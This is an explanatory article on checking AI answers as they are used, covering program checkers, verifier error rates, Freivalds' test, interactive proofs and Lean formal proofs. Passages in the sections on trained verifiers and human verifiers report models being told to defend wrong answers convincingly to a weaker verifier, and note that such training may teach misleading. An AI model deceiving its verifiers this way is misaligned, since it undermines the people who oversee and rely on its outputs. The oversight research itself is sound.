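# Active verification of AI outputs: checking answers as they are used

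## Checking an answer and scoring a model

Active verification of AI outputs means checking a particular answer from an AI system, by gathering evidence or running tests, when someone is about to rely on it. The answer may be a number, a piece of code, a legal citation or a summary of a contract. It usually comes from a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write text of its own. These models give wrong answers as fluently as right ones. The verifier is whatever accepts or rejects the answer, and may be a short program, a proof checker, a second model or a person.

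Most published figures on AI reliability are success rates on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MATH-500, for instance, has 500 mathematics problems with known answers, and a model that solves 450 of them scores 90%. Someone who gives the model a new problem of the same kind knows that it will probably get it right, but cannot tell from the score whether its answer is correct.

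The benchmark's grader also has an answer key, which the user lacks. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues measured how much the key helps. They had models grade answers to hard mathematics problems and compared the grades with the true ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), reached 0.72 without the key and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the key. Newer models would judge these problems better, but they still have no key when a user asks a question outside a benchmark.

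### Two senses of "active"

Verification can be active in two senses. First, the check can happen during use, on the output that somebody wants to use. Second, the verifier can gather evidence beyond the text in front of it. If a model reports a company's revenue for last year, looking up the figure in the company's annual report is active in both senses. So is running code that the model wrote to see what it does. When a model rereads its own answer before showing it, the check is active only in the first sense, because it uses only information already in the question, the answer or the model.

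Researchers use "verifier" and "verification" in different ways. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a verifier is a language model that receives a problem and a proposed answer, reasons about them without looking anything up, and returns "correct" or "incorrect". In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), it is a system that extracts the claims in a finished piece of work, runs procedures to test them and keeps the results as evidence for its verdict. Many software engineers use "verification" to mean a proof that a program is right on every possible input, so *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* (Namjoshi and Zuck, 2025) needed another name for checking each run as it happens. The claim that an AI product "verifies its answers" is therefore unclear unless the reader knows what the verifier had access to besides the answer.

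### Program checking

The idea of checking each answer is much older than language models. The computer scientist Manuel Blum began to publish on it in 1988. Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, presented it at a leading theory conference, and Blum and Kannan (1995) published a journal version. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, restate Blum's definition. Take a computational problem, any program P that is supposed to solve it, an input I, and a whole number k that sets the level of confidence. A checker is a second program, which may use random numbers and may call P repeatedly, and which meets two conditions:

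- If P is right on every input, the checker returns CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.
- If P is wrong on the input I, the checker returns BUGGY with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.

With k = 20, a wrong answer has less than one chance in a million of passing. This bound holds for every program P, however faulty. Neither condition covers a program that is right on I but wrong on some other input, so the checker may return either verdict. BUGGY therefore means that the program has a fault somewhere, but its answer on I could still be correct.

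A checker could meet this definition trivially by running a correct program for the problem and comparing the answers. Kompella and Adleman therefore require a checker to run much faster than any program that solves the problem. They give the example of modular exponentiation, which RSA encryption uses: raise a to the power b, divide by m and keep the remainder. Their checker relies on the identity a^b × a^f = a^(b+f). It picks f at random, gets a^f and a^(b+f) from the program being checked, and tests whether the three results satisfy the equation modulo m. If the program is wrong about a^b but right about the other two, the test fails. An earlier stage of the checker establishes that the program is right for most exponents, so a random f will probably expose the error, and repeating the test makes the chance of missing it as small as desired. The number of multiplications the checker needs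 grows with log log b, compared with log b for the fastest known way of doing the calculation itself. For a 2,048-bit exponent, that is roughly 11 against 2,048, before constant factors.

Kompella and Adleman compare this approach with the more familiar ones of testing a program and proving it correct. The defect found in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor in 1994 shows the limits of testing. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, traces it to five missing entries in a table and puts the error rate at about one in 9 billion random double-precision divisions. A tester who tried a billion random divisions would have had roughly a 90% chance of missing it. Checking each division as it is used doesn't depend on choosing a test case that exposes the fault. MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited* describes the first remedy considered for MATLAB, the company's numerical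 software, which was to compute x − y × z after each division z = x/y and see whether the result was too large. Blum and Wasserman (1996), in *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, went further and proposed routinely building suites of such checkers into hardware and software.

A proof would have excluded the fault for every pair of numbers before the chip left the factory, but proving real programs correct takes a lot of work. Namjoshi and Zuck report that proving one 1,000-line compiler transformation correct took some 10,000 lines of proof and more than a person-year. Making such a transformation produce evidence that a simple validator could check on each run took 200 extra lines and three person-weeks. However, this method catches a fault only when it occurs, leaving the user with a rejected answer and no replacement. It also adds computation to every use.

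The third option, checking each answer as it is used, looks attractive for language models because nobody can prove a model correct on every question people might ask it in plain English, and scoring it on a benchmark is a form of testing. The option carries over only in part, because Blum's checkers need an exactly defined problem, and "summarise this contract" is not one. Namjoshi and Zuck list the certification of machine-learning models on loosely specified tasks among their open questions.

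### When checking is easier than answering

Program checking is useful only if checking an answer takes less work than producing it. Sudoku is the standard example. Solving a hard puzzle can take an hour of trial and error. Checking a completed grid only requires confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once, and that the printed clues are still in place. Checking is easier because it involves only one grid, whereas solving requires a search through many that fail. Lu and colleagues note that the gap widens with size, since solving time for such puzzles grows exponentially and checking time only polynomially. *The Future of Facts* (2026) connects this asymmetry to the difference between the complexity classes P and NP in computer science, and to a parallel asymmetry in psychology, where people recognise a name more easily than they recall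 it.

Sometimes an answer is easier to check than to produce only if it comes with extra information, which computer scientists call a certificate. Namjoshi and Zuck give the example of sorting a list of numbers. One pass through the output shows whether the numbers are in order. Showing that they are the same numbers as before, with none lost or duplicated, is essentially as hard as sorting them again. But if the program also reports where each number stood in the original list, one more pass is enough to check this.

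Other answers have no obvious certificate. If a network has a route that visits every point exactly once, showing the route lets anyone check it quickly, but confirming that no such route exists could require going through every possible route. Many questions people ask language models present the same difficulty, such as whether a program is free of security holes or whether nobody has published a certain idea before.

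Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of tasks and found that having a model check the answers helped more on logic puzzles and mathematics than on social science, common knowledge or specialised science. Their explanation is that a model needs much the same knowledge to judge a factual answer as to produce it. A model that does not know a compound's melting point will struggle to tell whether a proposed value is right. A verifier that can consult a reference book is in a far better position than one that only reads the answer, which is why the second sense of "active" matters so much for factual claims.

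Even in mathematics, the advantage of checking over solving is easy to overstate. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had human annotators mark each step of three models' solutions to difficult open-ended problems, then had each model check its own steps. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving, which the paper takes as grounds for some optimism. But the comparison is lenient. A model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, because it would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps that were right. Scoring higher at checking takes some ability to find errors, but perhaps not much.

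### How much a pass is worth

The probability that an answer the verifier accepts is correct depends on the verifier's two error rates and on how often the model's answers are correct before verification.

Let p be the model's accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. Let t be the true acceptance rate, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and f the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Out of all the answers, a share pt is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The precision of accepted answers is the first of these divided by their sum:

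precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the same expression. Lu and colleagues subtract p from precision to measure the improvement due to the verifier, which they call "verifier gain". Suppose a verifier with t = 0.95 and f = 0.20 checks a model's answers to 1,000 easy questions, where the model is right 90% of the time, and 1,000 hard ones, where it is right 30% of the time.

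| | Easy questions (p = 0.9) | Hard questions (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 855 of 900 | 285 of 300 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 of 100 | 140 of 700 |
| Precision of accepted answers | about 98% | about 67% |
| Answers rejected | 125 | 575 |
| Share of rejected answers that were correct | 36% | about 3% |

With the same verifier and the same error rates, about one in 44 accepted answers is wrong on the easy questions and one in three on the hard ones. Passing the check therefore gives much weaker assurance on the questions where people most want a check. The verifier raises accuracy more on the hard questions (from 30% to 67%) than on the easy ones (from 90% to 98%), but a user who has to act on a single answer cares about the final accuracy. Rejections are more reliable on the hard questions, where a rejected answer is almost certainly wrong, than on the easy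 ones, where the verifier rejects a fair number of correct answers.

By the same formula, the odds that an accepted answer is correct equal the odds before the check multiplied by t/f, which is 4.75 here. To raise precision on the hard questions to 98%, t/f would have to be about 100, so the verifier could accept only about 1% of wrong answers instead of 20%. Raising t to 1 would increase precision only from 67% to 68%. If t and f are equal, the check does not improve precision at all. *Theoria* (2026), which describes a system that certifies some answers and declines others, notes that if such a system certified everything, its precision would fall to ordinary benchmark accuracy. The paper's remedy is to report precision together with coverage, the share of questions that get an accepted answer. Here, coverage is 87.5% on the easy questions and 42.5% on the hard ones.

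Some real verifiers accept wrong answers more often than the assumed f of 0.20. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight LLM judges (language models asked to score an output) on one model's answers to MATH-500. On average, the judges accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. At those rates, an accepted answer would be right about 94% of the time when p = 0.9, but only 44% when p = 0.3.

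The values of t and f also vary. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers, and found that verifiers recognise correct answers less often on harder problems. The results in the hard column of the table would therefore be worse than shown, because that column assumed the same t as the easy one. They also found that mistakes by strong models are harder to detect than mistakes by weak ones. Iyengar shows the same pattern with fixed software tests on 164 programming tasks, using a larger set of tests to establish which programs were correct. The basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o.

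Those two rates can cancel out a large difference in ability. If t stays at 0.95, and the weak model is right 30% of the time and the strong one 90%, precision is between 96% and 97% for both. Far more of the strong model's programs would pass the tests, but each one that passed would be about as likely to be correct as a passing program from the weak model. We therefore can't assume that a false acceptance rate measured on last year's model holds for this year's.

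### What benchmark scores can tell a user

The formula needs a value for p, and the obvious source is a benchmark. A benchmark gives a good estimate only if its questions closely match the user's. Models may also have seen the test questions in training, a concern Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University raises in Brodsky's IBM article *Beyond the leaderboard*. Multiple-choice tests can reward the wrong skill. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question, and it scored 83% on a two-option version of the TruthfulQA benchmark.

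The scoring program is itself a verifier with error rates of its own. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that rule-based programs for grading mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer but miss 7% to 14% of the right ones on average, and far more on general science questions. Some of that is a matter of settings. The audit in *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that two configurations of one grading library disagreed on 49.9% of its test cases, and papers almost never state which configuration they used. (Answer keys contain errors too.)

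A score also describes a model under test conditions, while people use a product built around it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, imagine two medical assistants that run on the same model. One passes on the model's first reply to a question about drug interactions. The other withholds an answer until it has the patient's history, medications and allergies. Both would get the same score if only the model were tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues also examined 16 benchmarks and found none that measures whether an output helps the user check it, for example by citing sources or flagging uncertainty. A model could therefore score higher on all 16 while its answers became harder to verify.

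Benchmarks are still better for choosing between models, though. Every model gets the same questions and is scored by the same rule, there are enough questions to average out luck, and anyone can repeat the test. A log of checked answers from daily work has none of these advantages. Two models used in different offices will have faced different questions, and the log records what the verifier accepted, which may differ from what was true.

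Benchmarks are also needed to measure t and f. Counting the wrong answers that a verifier accepts requires a set of outputs with trustworthy labels. *Hard2Verify* provides one for steps in mathematical arguments. Lu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues reused ordinary benchmarks by having verifiers judge answers whose correctness the researchers already knew. A company could do the same with a small, carefully labelled sample of its own questions. Iyengar's planning method starts from a labelled pilot of this kind. Error rates vary with the model that writes the answers, so the measurement has to be repeated each time that model changes.

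## Checks with a proven limit on error

The error rates t and f in the last section came from counting a verifier's mistakes on labelled examples. For some tasks, a mathematical proof can instead set an upper limit on how often the verifier accepts a wrong answer. The limit holds whatever system produced the answer, even one designed to cheat. Blum's program checkers had such a limit.

Researchers call a check sound if the chance that it accepts a false claim has an upper bound, whatever the system making the claim does. They call it complete if the chance that it accepts a true claim with honest support has a lower bound. Soundness therefore gives an upper bound on f, and completeness gives a lower bound on t. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier can be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything. Dumas and Kaltofen (2018),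 in *Essentially Optimal Interactive Certificates in Linear Algebra*, also require, as Kompella and Adleman did, that checking take less computation than computing the answer.

The soundness bound applies to each wrong answer separately, whereas guarantees calibrated on labelled data hold only on average over similar questions. A very small false-acceptance rate f also keeps accepted answers reliable on hard questions, where the model is rarely right. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in a million. Even if the model is right on only one question in 1,000, about 99.9% of the answers that pass are correct.

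### Freivalds' test

The simplest example is a test for matrix multiplication that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. It checks a claim that one matrix (a grid of numbers), C, is the product of two others, A and B. The verifier picks a vector v (a single column of numbers) by choosing each entry at random to be 0 or 1. It multiplies B by v, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times v. If C is the product, the two results are always equal.

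Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The true product has the rows (3, 2) and (7, 4). Suppose a model returns a C with the rows (3, 2) and (7, 5), so that the last entry is wrong. There are four possible vectors:

| v | Bv | A(Bv) | Cv | Verdict on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (5, 11) | (5, 12) | reject |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 7) | (3, 7) | accept |
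| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 4) | (2, 5) | reject |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |

The vector (1, 1) exposes the error. The vector (1, 0) misses it because its zero multiplies the column that contains the mistake. Half of the vectors reveal the error in this C, and at least half reveal an error in any wrong product, whatever its size. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a short proof. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row j and column k. With every other entry of v fixed, switching the k-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the j-th entry of (AB − C)v by a nonzero amount. At most one of the two choices can make that entry zero, so at least one vector in each such pair reveals the error.

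An incorrect product passes one round with probability at most 1/2. If each round uses a new random vector, it passes twenty rounds with probability at most 2^−20, or about one in a million.

For large matrices, the test also takes much less computation than repeating the multiplication. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications of numbers, while one round of the test takes about 3n². For n = 1,000, twenty rounds take 60 million multiplications instead of a billion, or about 17 times fewer. For n = 10,000 they take about 167 times fewer, and below n = 60 there is no saving. Dumas and Kaltofen note that the earlier checkers of Blum and Kannan take as long as a matrix multiplication, so they save no time on this problem.

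The vector v has to be unpredictable. A cheat who knew that the verifier would choose (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C. Normally the verifier avoids this by choosing v after it receives C. When it can't send a challenge, for instance because the answer is on a web page with its certificate, Dumas and Kaltofen derive the random choice from a cryptographic hash, a scrambled digest, of the input and the claimed answer. Any change to the answer then changes the challenge. However, the guarantee now depends on the unproven assumption that nobody can predict the hash.

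### Interactive proofs

Freivalds' test needs only the model's answer, but for other claims the verifier has to ask questions. In an interactive proof, a concept that dates from 1985, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks partly random questions, then accepts or rejects the claim.

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two networks of points and lines. The prover claims that they are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. Nobody knows of a short certificate that would show this in general. But the verifier can secretly pick one of the networks, shuffle the names of its points, and ask the prover which one it started from. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can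 always tell. If they are the same apart from the names, the shuffled copy carries no information about its origin, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is again about one in a million.

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that an interactive proof exists for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. This covers the last section's example of a network with no route that visits every point exactly once. However, the prover may need an impractical amount of computing power. Later protocols keep the prover's work within practical bounds, but for a narrower range of problems.

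### Models as provers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a language model to be the prover. Their Self-Proving Model gives an answer and then tries to prove to a verifier that the answer is correct. People write the verifier by hand for one task and prove that it is sound.

The soundness half of the guarantee is a property of the verifier, and it covers every question, every wrong answer and every prover, including one with unlimited computing power and access to the verifier's code. The other half, the model's success rate in convincing the verifier, is only an average over some distribution of questions, so a model that proves 96% of its answers could still fail on every question of the sort that one particular user asks. The verifier would reject those answers, so the user would not be misled.

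Amit and colleagues tried this on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6, and the numbers −1 and 3 prove it. Since 6 divides both 48 and 18, it is a common divisor. Since −1 × 48 + 3 × 18 = 6, every common divisor of 48 and 18 must also divide 6, so none is larger than 6. A wrong answer has no such proof, so the soundness error is zero.

The experiment used a tiny model with 6.3 million parameters and pairs of numbers up to 10,000. When trained only to answer, the model was right 99.8% of the time. When also trained on sample proofs, it gave 98.8% correct answers but proved only 60.3%. Further training that reinforced the proofs the verifier accepted raised this to 78.3%. Including intermediate steps of the calculation in the sample proofs worked best, giving 98.6% correct answers and 96.0% proved. In the 60.3% case, the verifier rejected nearly 40% of the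 answers, and about 97% of those were correct, so a rejection was very weak evidence that an answer was wrong. Each such model also learns just one task, and Euclid's algorithm already solves this one quickly and exactly, so the experiment demonstrates the idea but is not yet a useful tool.

In November 2026 Shu and colleagues published Merlin-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether general-purpose AI agents can act as provers without special training. It has 100 cases from 15 families of problems. The agent must submit a single certificate in 36 cases, get through several rounds of questions in 40, and satisfy an existing tool such as the proof assistant Lean in 24. The protocols accept a false claim with probability at most 2^−23, about one in 8 million, so the grading needs no LLM judge. All the claims are true, so the benchmark measures only how often an agent gets a true claim accepted.

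GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 62 cases over three runs, and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra passed 41.3. The 40 multi-round cases were especially hard for Terra, which passed 9.3 of them, while Sol passed 21. Many failures had little to do with mathematics. Terra made mistakes in following the protocol or using its tools on 45% of the multi-round cases. Sol made such mistakes on 17.5%, and it failed 8 of the 40 despite having the right method. Practical advice, such as writing down the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised Terra's passes from 9 to 14. General hints about the mathematics left the number at 9, while a strategy for the specific problem raised it to 22. Tools made an even bigger difference. On 18 of the certificate cases, Sol passed 12 with tools and 2 without.

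### Training the verifier too

All these verifiers are programs that people wrote and analysed, so they only work on tasks that people can define exactly. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) removes this restriction by training the verifier as well. In the main experiment, GPT-4o was the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met a description in plain English. The researchers had inserted a subtle bug into half the programs. After training, verifiers that could question a prover were around 11% more accurate than one trained alone. Some of that gain may reflect a weak baseline, because a later change to the training procedure made the lone verifier much more accurate.

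According to the theory behind the experiment, a perfect solution to the training game would be a sound and complete proof system. Real training finds only approximate solutions and tests the verifier only against the provers that arise during training. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that the theoretical results do not hold as strongly for trained models and that nobody should treat their methods as a guarantee of safety. They add that the method trains a strong model, at least in part, to mislead a weaker one, and that this skill might work on people.

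### A person as the verifier

In the protocol Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, the verifier is a person who could not have produced the model's argument and who sometimes makes mistakes when checking it. The protocol covers one fixed claim. If the model revises its answer, the review starts again.

1. The model states its case for the claim.
2. The person asks for a particular detail, the model supplies it, and the person carries out a prescribed check on it.
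3. If the check fails, the person rejects the claim. If it passes, a running score, which starts at 1, goes up.
4. The person accepts once the score reaches a threshold fixed in advance, and rejects if the allotted number of rounds runs out first.

The person may also ask for clarification, which uses a round and adds nothing to the score. The protocol's two error targets are δ, the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim, and γ, the highest tolerable chance of rejecting a true one. The threshold for the score is 1/δ, so a δ of 5% gives a threshold of 20.

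How much a passed check raises the score depends on two probabilities. Let q be the largest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person does it correctly, and let c be the smallest chance that the person does it correctly. The protocol allows for the worst case, in which every check done incorrectly passes. A false claim then passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), and each pass divides the score by this bound. With Freivalds' test, q is 1/2. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, each pass doubles the score, which reaches 32 after five passes. If the reviewer does the check correctly 90% of the time, the bound is 0.55, and five passes give a score of 19.9, just short of the threshold, so a sixth is needed.

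The threshold works because a false claim's score doesn't grow on average. Each round multiplies the score by 1/0.55 with probability at most 0.55 and otherwise reduces it to zero. Since the score starts at 1, it has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, even if the model adapts its answers to everything the person has asked so far.

A true claim can also be rejected, because one failed check is enough. In each round, the model has to give an adequate answer and the person has to check it correctly. If the model always does so and the person is right 90% of the time, a true claim has at least a 53% chance (0.9^6) of surviving six rounds. Extending the review to ten rounds would cut the bound on false acceptance from 2.8% to 0.25%, but the guarantee for true claims would fall to 35%. For some reviewers, no number of rounds meets the targets for both false acceptance and false rejection.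 For a reviewer who is right 98% of the time, with targets of 5% for false acceptance and 10% for false rejection, five rounds meet both targets but six miss the false-rejection target.

More rounds also mean less time for each. Zhang and colleagues model this with a formula in which reliability rises with effort and expertise and falls with mental load. In their worked example, a person checks the product of two 20 × 20 matrices. Redoing the whole multiplication would catch any error if the person made no slips, but the assumed chance of a slip is 6.2%, above the 5% target. Five rounds of Freivalds' test with the same total effort lower the error bound to 3.3% and accept a true product at least 91% of the time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on invented numbers. If the assumed mental load of the full multiplication is halved, that method meets both targets too.

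The hardest input to obtain is c. It has to hold at every point in every possible dialogue, including one in which the model gives accurate answers but presents them confusingly. An average success rate across reviewers would not show that it does, and nobody has yet tested the protocol on people.

The paper does report simulations in which a second language model took the person's place. The verifier model could accept, reject or challenge, but it used neither the prescribed checks nor the score, so the guarantees did not apply. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and from 513 multiple-choice questions in the harder Humanity's Last Exam. The table gives the share of the prover's first answers that the verifier accepted without revision.

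| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
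| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

These are estimates of f and t. On GPQA Diamond, when Haiku accepted Sonnet's answer, the odds that it was right rose by a factor of about 4.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, the factor for the same pair was below 1, so acceptance slightly lowered the odds, though the difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to challenge the claims it most needed to challenge.

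They also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer on each GPQA question. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18. Both rates are fairly low, but a soundness bound has to cover every strategy, and they tested only two.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

Many people would first think to check a long piece of work by checking random parts of it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser whose model has drawn up a schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Before questioning the model, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that each speaker is available at the given time and that no two overlapping sessions share a room. The organiser then draws requirements at random and checks each against the original records. If Lee has a keynote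 from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel starting at 10:15, drawing the requirement that Lee is available for the panel exposes the conflict, whatever the model says about it.

Suppose there are 50 requirements, the schedule breaks one of them, and the organiser never makes a mistake. Each draw misses the fault with probability 49/50, so n draws all miss it with probability (49/50)^n. Getting this below 5% takes 149 draws. Checking all 50 requirements once would take a third of the work and find the fault for certain. Even without repeats, the organiser would have to check 48 of the 50 to have a 95% chance of finding the fault.

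If ten of the 50 requirements are broken, each draw misses them with probability 40/50, and 14 draws are enough. Random spot checks are therefore good at ruling out widespread errors but bad at showing that there are none.

More checks are needed when the organiser makes mistakes or follows hunches. For 100 requirements and an organiser who is right 90% of the time, Zhang and colleagues calculate that acceptance at the 5% level takes 332 passed checks. If the organiser draws at random in only one round out of five and follows up suspicions in the rest, the number rises to 1,663. Following up suspicions may well be the better way to find a conflict, but it doesn't count towards the guarantee because no one can prove how often it works.

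Freivalds' test avoids this problem because multiplying by a random vector combines a whole row of entries into each number that the verifier compares. A single wrong entry then makes half of all possible checks fail. If a 1,000 × 1,000 product has one wrong entry, five random vectors give a better than 95% chance of detecting the error, while recomputing randomly chosen entries would take about 3 million draws to reach 95%. Much of the theory of interactive proofs is about re-encoding a computation so that a small error shows up almost everywhere.

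### Tasks that have the right structure

These methods need an exact definition of a correct answer and a check that catches any wrong answer with a known probability. Calculations with known inputs often meet both requirements. Cryptographic protocols can prove that a given program, run on given data, produced a given result, and Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note in *How to Avoid Debate* that such protocols are already in wide use. One could show that a total follows from the figures in a spreadsheet, but not that the figures are right.

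Tasks are harder to check when they repeatedly consult something outside the mathematics, such as a person's judgement or the web. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient protocol covers all such tasks. For example, if the result depends on every one of a thousand unpredictable human judgements, the verifier must obtain all thousand again. An earlier proposal has two models debate in front of the verifier, but it assumes that they are equally able and that one of them is honest. Chen and colleagues show that a single prover is enough if the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same when a small share of the judgements are wrong. If the result can tolerate errors in 1% of the judgements, one of their protocols needs on the order of 100 new ones, however many the original task used. This protocol assumes that a cheating prover has limited computing power.

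Robustness depends on the wording of the question. It is usually robust to ask whether most of the clauses in a long contract are acceptable, but not whether all of them are, and a single bad clause can be ruinous. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by putting each question to several people and taking the majority view. This protects against occasional mistakes by the people judging, but it doesn't make a bad clause easier to find.

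A model's overall accuracy is easier to certify than any one of its answers, because a few wrong grades barely change an average. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how an auditor can check a company's accuracy figure without trusting it. Measuring accuracy to within one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 graded outputs. The company can grade them and hand over the grades, and the auditor needs to regrade only about 100, chosen at random. To move the average by one point, the company would have to falsify about one grade in 100, so the auditor's sample would probably include a false one. The auditor still has to collect the 10,000 questions, and the figures of 10,000 and 100 leave out constant factors. The method is less precise when graders honestly disagree. If the company's graders and the auditor's differ on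 3% of outputs, the margin of error has to be wider than six points.

Most requests to language models lack this structure. Zhang and colleagues exclude creative work, contested judgements and questions about people's preferences, because these have no agreed truth to check against. They also exclude claims for which the evidence is unavailable. Even when a task is suitable, the guarantee covers only the claim as someone formalised it. An organiser who lists the rules about speakers and rooms but forgets that the main hall closes at six can carry out every check correctly and still accept a schedule that doesn't work.

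## Formal proof of mathematics and software

A formal proof removes the small chance of error that a randomised check leaves, and it can cover infinitely many cases at once, such as every possible input to a program. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as a mathematical proof with every step checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that people leave the checking to software called a proof assistant. The proof assistant most popular with mathematicians is Lean, which the computer scientist Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft.

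A proof assistant can check a proof regardless of who wrote it or why. Even if a language model produces millions of lines that nobody will ever read, the proof assistant rejects the proof if a single step doesn't follow. But as with the conference schedule, the guarantee covers only the theorem or specification that somebody wrote down.

### From a request to a checked proof

Suppose someone asks a model for a program that returns the largest number in a list. A person or a model first turns the request into a specification, a precise statement of the conditions a correct output must meet. The specification could require that, for every non-empty list, the result is in the list and no number in the list is greater. Without the first condition, a program could meet the specification by returning the largest number plus one, and without the second, it could do so by returning whichever number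 came first.

The model then writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The program might go through the list, keeping the largest number found so far. The proof shows that, after each step, the number kept is the largest of those examined. This is true after the first number, and each later step keeps it true, so it is true at the end of the list. The proof covers lists of any length, whereas tests can only try some lists.

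Finally, the proof assistant checks the proof. Lean does this with a component called the kernel. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura recommends a kernel of a few thousand lines, small enough for people to audit completely. In Dafny and Verus, two other verification tools, the programmer attaches conditions to the code and an automated solver supplies the routine logic. Tan (2026) writes in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that more automation makes proofs quicker to write but limits what they can express. It also usually means trusting the solver, which is much larger than a kernel.

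| Step | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|
| Turning the request into a specification | Whoever wrote the specification and compared it with the request |
| Writing the program and the proof | Nobody, as long as the writer can't tamper with the checker |
| Checking the proof | The checker's code and the logic behind it |
| Running the program | The compiler, the runtime library, the hardware and any code that the proof leaves out |

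In pure mathematics there is usually no program to run, so the last row drops out.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Under the hypothesis, the function equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at numbers whose real part is 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published a four-page note and released the proof itself only as code for Lean, so referees had no paper to read.

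The code was 17 million lines long. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expressed full confidence that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, with nearly 300,000 theorems.) They had confirmed four things, following a list that the mathematics blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), had published the week before:

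1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people found independently.
3. The theorem that the code proves is that statement and no other.
4. Several separate checkers accept the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives details of the second and fourth. All 175,187 modules compiled without an error, and nanoda, a checker that other programmers wrote in a different language, accepted the full proof in under half an hour. Sutherland also listed the axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof) behind the main theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones. This check matters because a library could contain an added axiom that assumes the result.

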